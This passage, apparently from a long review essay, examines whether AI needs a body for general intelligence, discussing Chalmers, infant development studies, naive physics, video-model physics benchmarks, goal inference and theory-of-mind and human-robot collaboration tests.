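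Chalmers denies that thinking requires senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna described something close to this, a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching each other. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers's simplest example is an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a system without obvious contradiction, so Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't.

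He then looks for such a reason in several theories of mind, including the theory that thinking involves the body. Each theory has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version of this one, some thinking depends on the body, and in the strong version, all of it does. Only the strong version would rule out the arithmetic machine, and Chalmers finds the weak one much better supported. It is hard to see why the concept of two must have a sensory ingredient, even if the concept of red has one.

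Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would have a narrow mental life. It could not fully grasp the concepts of red, painful or loud, or know how to ride a bicycle. Language would greatly extend what it could think about. If it could read and write, it could think about Barack Obama, because the name would have reached it through a chain of speakers that began with him. Other people's senses can therefore connect a machine's words to the world, which directly answers Harnad. Even with language, a pure thinker would not fully understand colours or bodily actions like walking and dancing.

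Chalmers makes a good case that thought without a body is possible in principle, but he says explicitly that he is not arguing that language models think. The limits he accepts on thought without a body also matter more for general intelligence than for thought itself, because a machine that understood only arithmetic could think but would have almost no generality.

People with severe paralysis are a more familiar counterexample. The physicist Stephen Hawking worked for decades while motor neurone disease left him almost completely unable to move, so a person can reason at the highest level without being able to walk or pick things up. Defenders of embodiment can reply that Hawking still had a body, could see and hear, and had moved normally until he was a young man. Chalmers allows for such cases by wording the thesis he attacks as the claim that thinking requires "having had" the capacity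 to sense, since a person might lose a sense and keep the thoughts it made possible. Hawking's case therefore leaves open whether he needed a moving body earlier in life to become capable of doing physics.

### Is a body needed to acquire intelligence?

There is good evidence that movement helps the human mind develop. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Smith and Gasser defend the embodiment hypothesis, that intelligence emerges from an agent's sensing, moving and interacting with its environment. They draw on experiments with infants, two of which are especially useful because the researchers changed what the infants experienced and then measured the effect.

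The first experiment concerned transparency. Nine-month-olds are better at getting a toy out from under a box with an opening on one side when the box is opaque. When it is transparent, they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home. The parents' only instruction was to leave the buckets in the toy box. A month later, the infants who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a transparent box, while the others still failed. By touching the transparent buckets, the first group had learned which faint visual cues go with a solid surface.

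In the second experiment, an experimenter hides a toy several times at one place, A, and the infant finds it there. Then the experimenter hides it at another place, B, while the infant watches. After a few seconds, infants of eight to ten months typically reach for A again. They stop making this mistake at about the time they begin to move around on their own. When researchers put infants who could not yet crawl into baby walkers, which got them moving three or four months early, they also learned to search correctly sooner. Smith and Gasser's explanation is that moving over, into and around things gives an infant new information about where objects are.

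Both experiments support the claim that bodies help people acquire intelligence, but they do not show that a body is necessary, because every infant in them had one. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a person born without any working senses, including the bodily ones, would never develop the ability to think, but he does not extend this to machines. Smith and Gasser also describe human learning as quite flexible. Blind children, for example, use their other senses to develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children. The last of their six lessons from babies is that learning a language "changes everything", because it lets a child form more abstract distinctions.

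Paolo and colleagues apply this line of thought to AI. They argue that language models learn from a fixed collection of data and then stop, whereas an intelligent agent has to act, observe the results and keep revising what it knows. They cite an experiment by Held and Hein (1963), in which one kitten could move and control a carousel while another rode in it passively. Both kittens received the same visual input, but only the active one developed normal vision. This is striking evidence that a kitten's visual system needs feedback from its own movement, but weak evidence that learning mathematics or law requires a body.

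The position paper's conclusion also depends on an unusually broad definition. Paolo and colleagues, who work for the telecommunications company Huawei, count anything as embodied if it can perceive its environment, interact with it, learn from it and adapt. One of their examples is a network router that adjusts to its traffic. They also consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because those systems learn almost entirely from interacting with users. Their argument for learning through interaction may well be sound, but it doesn't support building robots if a router counts as embodied.

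Brooks also made an argument about learning, based on evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move about competently, but a comparatively short time after that to produce language and abstract reasoning. He inferred that perception and movement were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple for a creature that already had them. Evolution did follow that order, but engineers have since gone a long way in the opposite order, building machines that write and reason well while still struggling with housework.

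Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks a machine that masters language gains general ability along with it. People write about nearly everything they do, so a system that predicts text well has to learn a great deal about what the text describes. For example, to continue a story in which somebody drops a cup on kitchen tiles, it helps to know that the cup will probably break and how people feel when that happens.

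In 2026, AI systems without robot bodies proved major mathematical theorems, which counts against the claim that a machine needs a body to acquire intelligence, at least mathematical intelligence. This does not refute Harnad's argument about meaning, because he allowed that ungrounded symbols might perform well. The systems also relied on bodies indirectly, since they learned from text written by people who could see and handle things.

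Chalmers reports other evidence that a model can learn more from text than one might expect. A language model trained on text about colours or directions in space arranged them internally in nearly the same pattern as a model that had also learned from images. The text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the version that could process images usually got similar marks in written examinations such as those for law school. But these were all questions about words, on which a model without a body should do best.

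Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison for knowledge of sensation and movement in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 English words that people had rated in two large surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Of the 18 dimensions rated, seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no explicit connection with the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement with different parts of the body, such as the hand and arm or the foot and leg.

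The team asked four models to rate the same words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human participants, but ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked to what extent "human beings" experience each thing.

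Because people disagree about such ratings, Xu and colleagues compared how closely a model's ratings matched a person's with how closely two people's ratings matched each other. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less closely than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
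| Not tied to sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's. When the team averaged the ratings, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap remained after the team allowed for how concrete or abstract the words were.

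Learning from images may have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on dimensions closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26 percent. But the companies also changed other things between these models and did not publish the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, did about as well as GPT-4, which makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's improvement to images.

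The study supports a limited version of the claim about learning. Text conveys less about how things feel and how people move than about whether things are pleasant or exciting, and the gap is largest where Chalmers expected a machine without senses to have trouble. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in words, in which case more or better text could close the gap. Or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved, in which case text could not close it. Their data don't show which explanation is correct, and the ratings are old, with those from the GPT models dating from May and June 2023. The ratings also don't measure physical skill, since a model could accurately rate how much people use their hands with a spectacle frame and still be unable to handle one without breaking it.

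### Do physical tasks belong in a fair test?

Tan and Jaiswal defend both the claim about learning and the claim about testing, and their case for the second is better. On learning, they argue that language gives only an interpretation of reality and leaves out most of the conditions that make a sentence true. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that the pork is cooked and clean and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. Any single sentence leaves out such conditions, but other sentences can supply them, as Tan and Jaiswal's own explanation does. They also argue that every explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on other people having eaten similar bananas safely. That makes the knowledge depend on somebody having a body, but whoever is asking doesn't need one.

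Tan and Jaiswal conclude that only a robot that had done well in uncontrolled, real-world interactions over an extended period would fully convince most discerning researchers that it had general intelligence. They argue by ruling out other tests. Machines had already beaten people at chess without convincing anyone that they had general intelligence, and most researchers remained unconvinced after language models passed examinations in many subjects. Written tests of common sense would persuade some researchers, but whoever writes a question simplifies the situation by choosing what to mention. The real world is unpredictable, keeps changing while a machine decides what to do, and never repeats itself exactly.

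The argument is right about written questions. A question about a broken cup tells the machine that the cup is broken, whereas the robot in the flat has to notice it. But the rest of the argument concerns what would persuade researchers in 2023, and opinions can change as machines improve. Failure would also be harder to interpret than success. A robot that ran a household well for a year would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a machine that failed might lack intelligence or just have poor hands.

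Hawking could not have cleaned the kitchen either, and nobody would conclude that he lacked general intelligence. But he could have told a helper what to do about the milk, the broken cup and the child. Letting a machine direct a competent helper in the same way would make the test fairer to machines without hands, while still requiring them to deal with a real kitchen. Passing that test would not show that the machine could do the cleaning itself, which anyone claiming embodied AGI would also have to show.

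## What must the agent understand about the physical world?

A machine that directs a helper around the kitchen still has to know how milk, glass and newspaper behave. Most of this knowledge is so ordinary that the woman in the flat wouldn't think to include it in her instructions. The machine must understand that her father's glasses still exist while a newspaper covers them, which psychologists call understanding object permanence. A hand cannot pass through a cupboard door, because both are solid. A plate pushed too far over the edge of the table loses its support and falls. The contents of a rubbish bag move with the bag unless it splits. Liquids and soft materials are harder to predict than rigid ones, since milk runs into the gaps between the tiles and a cloth lands in a different shape every time. Events also cause other events, so if the robot knocks a pan off the counter, the pan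 may hit the broom, and the broom may fall towards the child.

The robot also needs to know about its own body, including how far it can reach, how much it can lift and whether its arm will fit behind the fridge. Once it is holding something, it has to judge the contact forces by touch, because a firm grip on a wet plate can look the same to a camera as a grip that is about to slip.

### Hayes's plan to write it all down

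In 1978 the AI researcher Pat Hayes proposed in his "Naive Physics Manifesto" that researchers write this knowledge down as axioms. Naive physics is what people know about the physical world without having studied physics. Hayes wanted a single formal theory that covered the whole range of everyday physical phenomena in reasonable detail. He preferred to write it in first-order logic, a language for exact statements about objects and their relations. One axiom might state that when a closed container moves, its contents move with it. A program could then deduce that carrying the bag to the bin also carries the broken cup there.

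Hayes divided the work into clusters of closely linked concepts, such as support, liquids, and inside and outside. Each member of a committee would formalise one cluster, and the committee would meet to fit the clusters together. He wanted to leave the programming until later, because people who have a working program too easily conclude that the knowledge in it must be right.

Researchers admired the manifesto, but hardly anyone followed it, and the committee never met. The job was enormous, and no one was sure what belonged in the theory. Hayes described a two-hour debate about whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room. People's beliefs about such things differ and may be inconsistent, and in standard logic a single contradiction lets a program prove any statement.

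It was equally hard to decide how general an axiom should be. Anyone who bakes knows that thinner dough makes more biscuits. This could be an axiom of its own, or it could follow from general facts about volume, area and thickness. The general facts apply to many more situations, but they look less like what a child believes. Much physical knowledge also involves shapes that people can't put into words. Most people can see that a bump on a screw's thread will cause more trouble than a small pit, but few could describe the shape of a screw.

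Some researchers continued to work on smaller parts of the problem. Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, gave axioms for proving that a liquid can be poured from one container into another, given only qualitative information about the containers' shapes and motions. Pouring alone therefore needed a separate paper 32 years after the manifesto, and that paper covered only slowly moving solid objects, which excludes cases such as the splash from a dropped cup. A robot would also have to work out the containers' shapes from its camera images before it could use the axioms.

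### Measuring surprise

Most researchers now train neural networks on video instead of writing axioms, and hope that the networks learn the physics. They can't read what a network has learned the way they could read a list of axioms, so they need another way to find out.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with babies. They use the violation-of-expectation test, which measures how long an infant looks at a possible event and at an impossible one. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that they expected something else. By this measure, five-month-old infants expect hidden objects to continue to exist.

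For an AI system, researchers replace looking time with a number called surprise, which can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. Suppose a cereal box slides in front of a cup and then away. In one video the cup is still there, and in another it has vanished. A model that gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a surprise of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, for the first video and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, for the second. The model is right about this pair because the impossible event has the higher surprise. A model that gave the outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 would have surprises of about 0.92 and 0.51, so it would be wrong. A model that guesses at random will be right on about half of such pairs.

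Many video models do not output probabilities, so researchers use prediction error in their place. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write it as

$$S(x,a) = d(p(f_C(x),a), f_T(x)).$$

Here *x* is the video, and *f*<sub>C</sub> turns the part the model may see into a list of numbers describing it. The predictor *p* uses that description, and the action *a* if there is one, to predict a description of the rest. The function *f*<sub>T</sub> describes what really happened, and *d* is the distance between that description and the predicted one. If the prediction errors follow a bell-shaped or similar distribution with a fixed spread, a greater distance means the event was less probable, so the two measures agree.

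Possible events can also be surprising. When a cup smashes on the tiles, a good model might give the exact pattern of shards a probability of only 0.01. That is a surprise of 4.61, more than the 3.00 for the vanished cup. Testers therefore usually compare two videos that are identical except that one contains an impossible event.

### How well video models do

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, made up of 1,416 computer-generated videos in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise it should roll straight on. Swapping the endings of these two possible videos gives two impossible ones. Each movement of the ball therefore appears once as possible and once as impossible, so a model gains nothing by favouring one kind of movement. Something goes out of sight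 in every video, and the set covers permanence, solidity, continuous motion and "immutability", the principle that objects keep their shape.

People judged the videos one at a time, and the majority vote of three annotators was right for 96.4 percent of the main set, where chance is 50 percent. The best model, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5 percent. It is a video model from Meta that learns by predicting descriptions of hidden parts of a video instead of its pixels. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best multimodal language model, at 55.6 percent. The model scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The first V-JEPA had scored 98.3 percent on the original IntPhys, which has much simpler scenes.

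The 2026 results on IntPhys 2 are only slightly better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of video generators and video encoders, and all of them scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks trained only on still images. It measured how smoothly each network's description of the scene changed from frame to frame and classified the more irregular video as the impossible one. Each network scored between 58.8 and 61.7 percent, which is better than V-JEPA 2, but the paper explicitly does not claim that the networks represent physics. Combining the four raised the score to 93.3 percent, which is so far above the individual scores that it needs replication.

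Models can also be good with one material and bad with another. Internò and colleagues give results for LikePhys, a benchmark with 12 kinds of scene. The larger version of the video generator Wan2.1 favoured the possible video in 85 percent of pairs showing a fluid, but in only 36 percent of those showing a river and 37 percent of those showing draped cloth.

Hristov and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error responds to physics or only to movement. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The ball should stop only when there is a platform, but in both settings the average error was higher when it stopped. A ball that fell through the solid platform therefore produced less error on average than one that landed on it. A model that always behaved like this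 would score exactly 50 percent on groups of four videos like those in IntPhys 2.

The team then used a single error threshold to call videos impossible, which wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the possible ones. In other clips, shifting the colours throughout lowered the error, and repeating one still frame raised it. Prediction error is therefore a poor warning signal for a household robot, which sees each event once and has no matching video for comparison.

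Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, directly examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a hidden object. They hid the part of the picture containing a ball and checked whether the model's prediction for that part was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. For a moving ball, the prediction switched to "no ball" within 0.3 seconds. For a stationary ball, it stayed closer to "ball" in 13 to 41 percent of scenes, depending on the size of the model. When a container closed over the ball and carried it along, the model lost the ball completely. Nvidia's Cosmos model did better with a stationary ball, keeping it for more than two seconds, but also failed with the moving container. The robot in the flat would have the same trouble if the grandfather carried off the newspaper with his glasses folded inside it.

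The result depends partly on how much else is visible. One version of V-JEPA 2 kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds when Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the remaining picture. The failure was also easy to correct. After 3,000 steps of extra training on computer-generated containers, the model's predictions included the ball in every scene, up from 5 percent. This training also raised its score on the original IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 percent, but extra training without any containers raised the score too. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned object permanence.

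V-JEPA 2 almost matches people's accuracy on Physion, a benchmark in which the viewer watches about 1.5 seconds of simulated video and predicts whether two marked objects will touch. Guessing gives about 50 percent. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on V-JEPA 2's internal states with about 8,000 example videos. The classifiers averaged 73.2 percent, against 74.2 percent for people, but the scores varied a lot across the eight kinds of scene, six of which are shown in the table.

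| Scene | V-JEPA 2 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6 | 63.8 |
| Containment | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Towers | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 67.7 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 |

The model did better than people on containment and on towers, which test support. It did worse on dominoes and rolling objects, where the answer depends more on what happens after the video stops. Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on patterns in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next, but their evidence is correlational. The model's majority answer differed from people's on 26.4 percent of the videos, while two halves of the human group differed on only 4.8 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the majority votes of two groups of about 50 people will agree much more often than two individuals would.

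### Describing, predicting and acting

A model can describe physics fluently and still misjudge the physics in a video. *PhyGround* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of generated videos with people's. In one video, two steel ball bearings collide and stop. People rated the collision 4.7 for realism, while Gemini rated it 1 and wrote that it violated the conservation of momentum. Two equal balls that meet head-on at the same speed can stop without violating that law, though steel balls would normally bounce. In another video, people rated the gravity 1 and Gemini rated it 5. Both examples were chosen to illustrate the disagreement, so they do not show how common it is.

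Such mistakes matter because researchers use language models to grade other systems. *RoboProbe* (2026) checks videos generated by robot world models for contact errors, such as an object lifting before the gripper has touched it. For several of its scores, Gemini looks at 16 frames from each video and decides whether there is an error. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) argues that multimodal language models are unreliable judges of these abilities.

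*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a gap between describing and predicting. It tested 30 models on still pictures of chain reactions, using 427 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in a pair differ in one quantity that decides whether a person lives or dies. In one pair, a ball sets off two rows of dominoes, and at the end a small ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw. If the small ball outweighs the counterweight on the other arm, spikes come down on a person lying below. The counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide in one picture and 1.5 in the other, and the wider one is just heavy enough to keep the seesaw from tipping. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction but predicted the wrong outcome for both pictures.

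Random guessing about that one person's fate would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on the full benchmark, at 75 percent. When Ferrara wrote out the calculation that decides the outcome and supplied the quantities it needed, leading models scored between 80 and 92 percent. Misreading the picture explains few of the errors, because replacing it with exact coordinates changed the unaided scores of three Claude models by at most 6 points. The models mostly failed to find the right quantity and calculate it themselves. They were also overconfident. In most cases, four Claude models put the probability of death at 80 percent or above or at 20 percent or below, and these confident answers were right only 59 to 63 percent of the time.

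DominoBench is a hard test, though. Every pair is close to a tipping point, and a still picture does not show some of the necessary quantities, such as the speed of a ball. Ferrara also did not measure how well people do on it. A household robot can often avoid needing this kind of precision by leaving a margin, for example by pushing a plate well back from the edge of the table.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), does compare models with people, using questions that need no calculation, such as whether a vehicle will fit between two parked cars. On the physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 percent. The answers are free text, so there is no fixed chance level, but the same model scored 5.5 percent on these questions without seeing the pictures or videos. The human score is high partly because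 the team kept only questions on which reviewers agreed unanimously. Misjudging size and fit was the main cause of the models' failures on questions about what is feasible or within reach. A robot with this weakness might reach behind the fridge and get its arm stuck.

Acting on a prediction is harder still, because the agent has to predict the results of its possible actions and choose between them in time to act. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes a version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the state that would follow from the current state and a candidate action. A planner can use these predictions to compare many actions, pick the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carry it out and observe the new state.

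*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. The model could handle objects with a Franka robot arm, although none of the data came from that robot and Meta had not trained the model for the task. But it needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is long enough for the four-year-old to walk across the kitchen and step on the broken cup. A planner that generated full images needed about 4 minutes.

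Hristov and colleagues found that three other models of this type do use the actions they receive, since the prediction error rose when the team paired the same outcome with a wrong action. But changing the colours also affected the error. If a planner chooses actions by this kind of distance, it could choose a worse one when the light changes.

Babies also don't always act on what they expect. At five months they expect hidden objects to go on existing, but months later they still reach for a toy in its old hiding place, a mistake that Smith and Gasser describe.

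### World models or more robot data?

Fung and colleagues expect learned world models to close these gaps. The robot arm that needed only 62 hours of robot data is good evidence for their view, because nearly all of the training used ordinary video, which is far cheaper to collect. Xie and Alanwar's extra training also supports that view, because the model learned to keep track of a ball in a container from computer-generated scenes, without any new robot data.

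Many developers of vision-language-action models rely heavily on recordings of robots at work. Unlike internet video, these recordings link each camera image to the robot's next movement. This approach has produced models such as π0.5, which people have so far used mostly for familiar kinds of work.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, gives some support to the second camp by arguing that watching may not be enough. Touch is probably the best example. A video of someone lifting a wet plate does not record how hard they squeezed, and none of the benchmarks above measures whether a system can judge this. A model could try to infer the force from what happens to the plate, but a robot with sensors in its fingers can measure it directly. More robot data would help here only if the robots collecting it have such sensors.

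The two sides used different robots and tasks, so their results cannot show which approach is better. The approaches also overlap, since V-JEPA 2 needed some robot data before it could control an arm. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same tasks, with the same robot and the same hours of robot data. The tasks could include lifting a wet plate or finding glasses that someone has carried away inside a newspaper.

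## What must the agent understand about people?

Once the robot has found the grandfather's glasses, it has to decide whether to wake him to hand them over. This decision depends on social competence, not on knowing how newspapers and glasses frames behave. Social competence has several parts.

The agent has to infer people's goals and beliefs from what they do, and to make sense of vague requests. When the woman said "clean the kitchen", she probably meant the floor and counters but not the inside of the oven. The robot has to take turns and share work, so that it doesn't start wiping the counter while her father is chopping onions there. It should keep a suitable distance from people and follow the household's norms, which might include knocking before entering a bedroom. It also has to know whose instruction to follow, since the woman wants the kitchen cleaned and her father has told the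 robot to leave it alone.

In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta and Dumas (2022) called social interaction the "dark matter" of AI. They criticized most research for treating intelligence as something an individual develops alone, by exploring a world of objects. Researchers have since built tests for most of these social abilities, though the tests often use simulated people.

### Working out what someone wants

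Suppose the grandfather stops in front of a closed cupboard with his hands full. He may want to put dishes away, or he may want a snack. The robot can reason backwards from the action to the goal with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the goal, times the goal's prior probability (how likely the goal was before the robot saw the action). Someone putting dishes away would probably arrive with full hands, so let the probability of full hands given that goal be 0.8. Someone who wanted a snack would usually put things down first, so let the probability given that goal be 0.1. If both goals have a prior of 0.5, multiplying gives 0.40 for the dishes and 0.05 for the snack. Dividing each by their total, 0.45, gives probabilities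 of 0.89 and 0.11.

The priors can matter as much as the action. If the grandfather nearly always has a snack at this hour, the robot might start with 0.9 for the snack and 0.1 for the dishes. The products are then 0.09 and 0.08, and the probability that he is putting dishes away falls to 0.47.

The robot doesn't always need to know the man's goal. Opening the cupboard helps with either goal, so the robot can do that at once. Taking the dishes from him and stacking them on the shelf helps only if he wants to put them away. A simple rule is to ask when the probability of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of a mistake, is greater than the bother of a question. If the chance of being wrong is 0.11, the robot should ask only if a mistake would be more than nine times as bad as the bother of a question. If the chance is 0.47, it should ask if a mistake would be a little over twice as bad. The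 rule assumes that his answer will make his goal clear. A question is also more bother if he is asleep or if it is the tenth that morning.

An agent can interpret a vague request in much the same way, by treating the words as the action. If the woman had wanted the oven scrubbed, she would probably have mentioned it, so "clean the kitchen" is weak evidence that she wanted it scrubbed.

*PACT* (2026) measures the trade-off between helping well and asking few questions. A robot assists a simulated person over several days. In the harder version, the person's intention involves five tasks, and the robot must infer what help would be useful after seeing a video of only the first. The evaluation also tests whether past interactions improve later help, which is important in a home because a robot that remembers where the plates go has to ask only once.

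### GenEA

The cupboard example assumes likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1, but a robot would have to calculate them. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Their model, GenEA (Generative Embodied Agent), takes a possible goal, works out how a person could physically achieve it, and checks whether the observed action belongs to one of the more efficient plans.

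GenEA plans on three levels. It chooses an action from a short list, such as picking up a block or putting it in its final place. It then calculates how the body would move, with some random error in where the movement ends. Finally, a physics engine simulates how gravity and contact affect the objects. The physics can change which plan is best. For example, pulling out one block may let the blocks above it drop to where the person wants them.

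The cost *C* of a plan π is the kinetic energy of its movements, and its probability is

$$P(\pi \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{-\kappa C(\pi)}.$$

A larger κ means GenEA models people as more efficient. In the first experiment κ was 3.1, so each extra unit of cost made a plan about 22 times less probable. GenEA assigns every goal the same prior probability.

Shah and colleagues compared GenEA with people in three preregistered experiments of 60 participants each. In the first, participants saw hands picking up one or two blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In other trials, they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two actions had come before it. GenEA's preferences correlated at 0.88 with the participants' average ratings. In the second experiment, participants judged whether someone had rearranged blocks with one hand or two, and the correlation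 was 0.93.

In the third experiment, participants rated how hard it would be for a figure to walk and jump across a row of platforms, and their ratings correlated at 0.91 with GenEA's. People rated wooden platforms harder to cross than stone ones, which are heavier and less likely to topple. GenEA did too, but a version without the physics engine did not. In all three experiments, GenEA matched people's judgments better than that version, simple rules of thumb and OpenAI's GPT-5, though newer language models might come closer. In the two block experiments, people also answered faster when GenEA favoured one option more strongly.

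This is good evidence that people combine knowledge of bodies, objects and goals when they watch somebody act, but weaker evidence that GenEA would help a household robot. The correlations measure how closely GenEA agreed with people's guesses, not whether the guesses were right. Participants usually had two options to choose from, whereas a household robot would have no such list of what the grandfather might want. The researchers defined the possible actions by hand, gave GenEA the exact positions of the objects because it has no vision system, and did not run it on a robot.

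Equal priors also leave out habits such as an afternoon snack. GenEA plans from the true positions of objects, so it could misread a person who is mistaken about where things are.

### Knowing what someone believes, and acting on it

If the grandfather looks for his glasses on the bedside table, he probably believes he left them there. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people, and to use these to explain and predict their behaviour. In a common written test, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the reader has to say where the owner will look for it.

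A machine can pass such a test and still behave badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's mental states or behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to those predictions. A robot with only the literal kind could answer correctly that the grandfather doesn't know about the broken cup, yet fail to warn him when he walks into the kitchen in his socks.

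*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on the same tasks. AI agents in a simulated house each have some private information and can send only a limited number of messages. In a simple case, one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm that it is there. The second agent may be unable to see the table, so the first has to realise that it should tell the second. In the paper's notation, *K*<sub>a</sub>(φ) means "agent *a* knows the fact φ", and *K*<sub>a</sub>(*K*<sub>b</sub>(φ)) means "agent *a* knows that agent *b* knows it". The tasks go up to three levels. At the end of each attempt, the researchers ask the agents what the others know.

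On the hard set, none of the seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, but they averaged 45 percent on the questions about beliefs. The standard for acting is much stricter, but the gap remains if we count single attempts. Gemini Pro completed 6.7 percent of the hard tasks and got 63.3 percent on the questions. The agents could complete every task when they all had the same information, and 93 percent of the failures that the team examined came from poor coordination, such as not passing on something a partner needed.

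Models don't always answer better than they act, though. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39.2 percent of the tasks but scored only 27.5 percent on the questions. The hard tasks also came from a process that deliberately built on models' earlier failures, and no people took part. The study shows that a model's literal theory of mind can be better or worse than its functional theory of mind, so a tester has to measure behaviour directly.

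Written questions about beliefs also leave out gaze and timing. In the kitchen, the robot may have to notice from the child's gaze that she is heading for the milk, and its warning helps only if it comes before she steps on the cup.

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested 11 vision-language models on a task in which one simulated character knows which of two boxes contains money and has to help or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. Most of the models could not give coherent signals about where the money was. When the signals were clear, the other character still failed to use them. A system from earlier work by Yan and others, which has a separate module for tracking beliefs, succeeded in every condition, so the task was possible. The vision-language models were all fairly small, with at most 15 billion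 parameters, and larger ones may do better.

The agent must understand the timing of conversation. In *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human-Robot Conversation* (2026), two human raters judged whether a robot answered at appropriate times, avoided interrupting, let the person interrupt it and left suitable pauses. A model could get full marks on a written test of beliefs and still lack these skills.

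### Working with people

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, is the best-known test of shared housework. It contains 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses, such as clearing the candles off a table before bringing the plates. In the study, 129 people tried tasks alone, with another person, or with a simulated robot controlled by a language model. The table shows the results, where fewer steps mean faster work.

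| Who did the task | Success (%) | Average steps | Share done by the robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93 | 3,047 | None |
| Two people, one controlling the robot | 93 | 2,370 | 59 |
| A person and a large language model | 91 | 4,268 | 16 |
| A person and a smaller, specially trained model | 92 | 3,443 | 26 |

People worked faster with a human partner than alone, but slower with an AI partner. The smaller model was the better partner, probably in part because it made decisions 8.6 times faster. Success stayed high with both models because people adapted to the models' mistakes.

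When a language model controlled both the robot and its simulated partner, success fell to 30 percent. The same kind of team succeeded 73 percent of the time with perfect perception and movement, so poor social skills can't account for the whole drop. Coordination problems are easier to see in the number of steps. Under those conditions, two model-controlled agents needed 3,295 steps for tasks that one agent finished in 2,519, with the same success rate, and they often repeated each other's work. These were Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

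*CoCoBench* (2026) separates four problems in shared housework: who does which job, what has to happen first, how to avoid needing the same thing at the same time, and how to hand something over. For example, if the robot slices bread for the grandfather to serve, it has to put the slices within his reach before he needs them.

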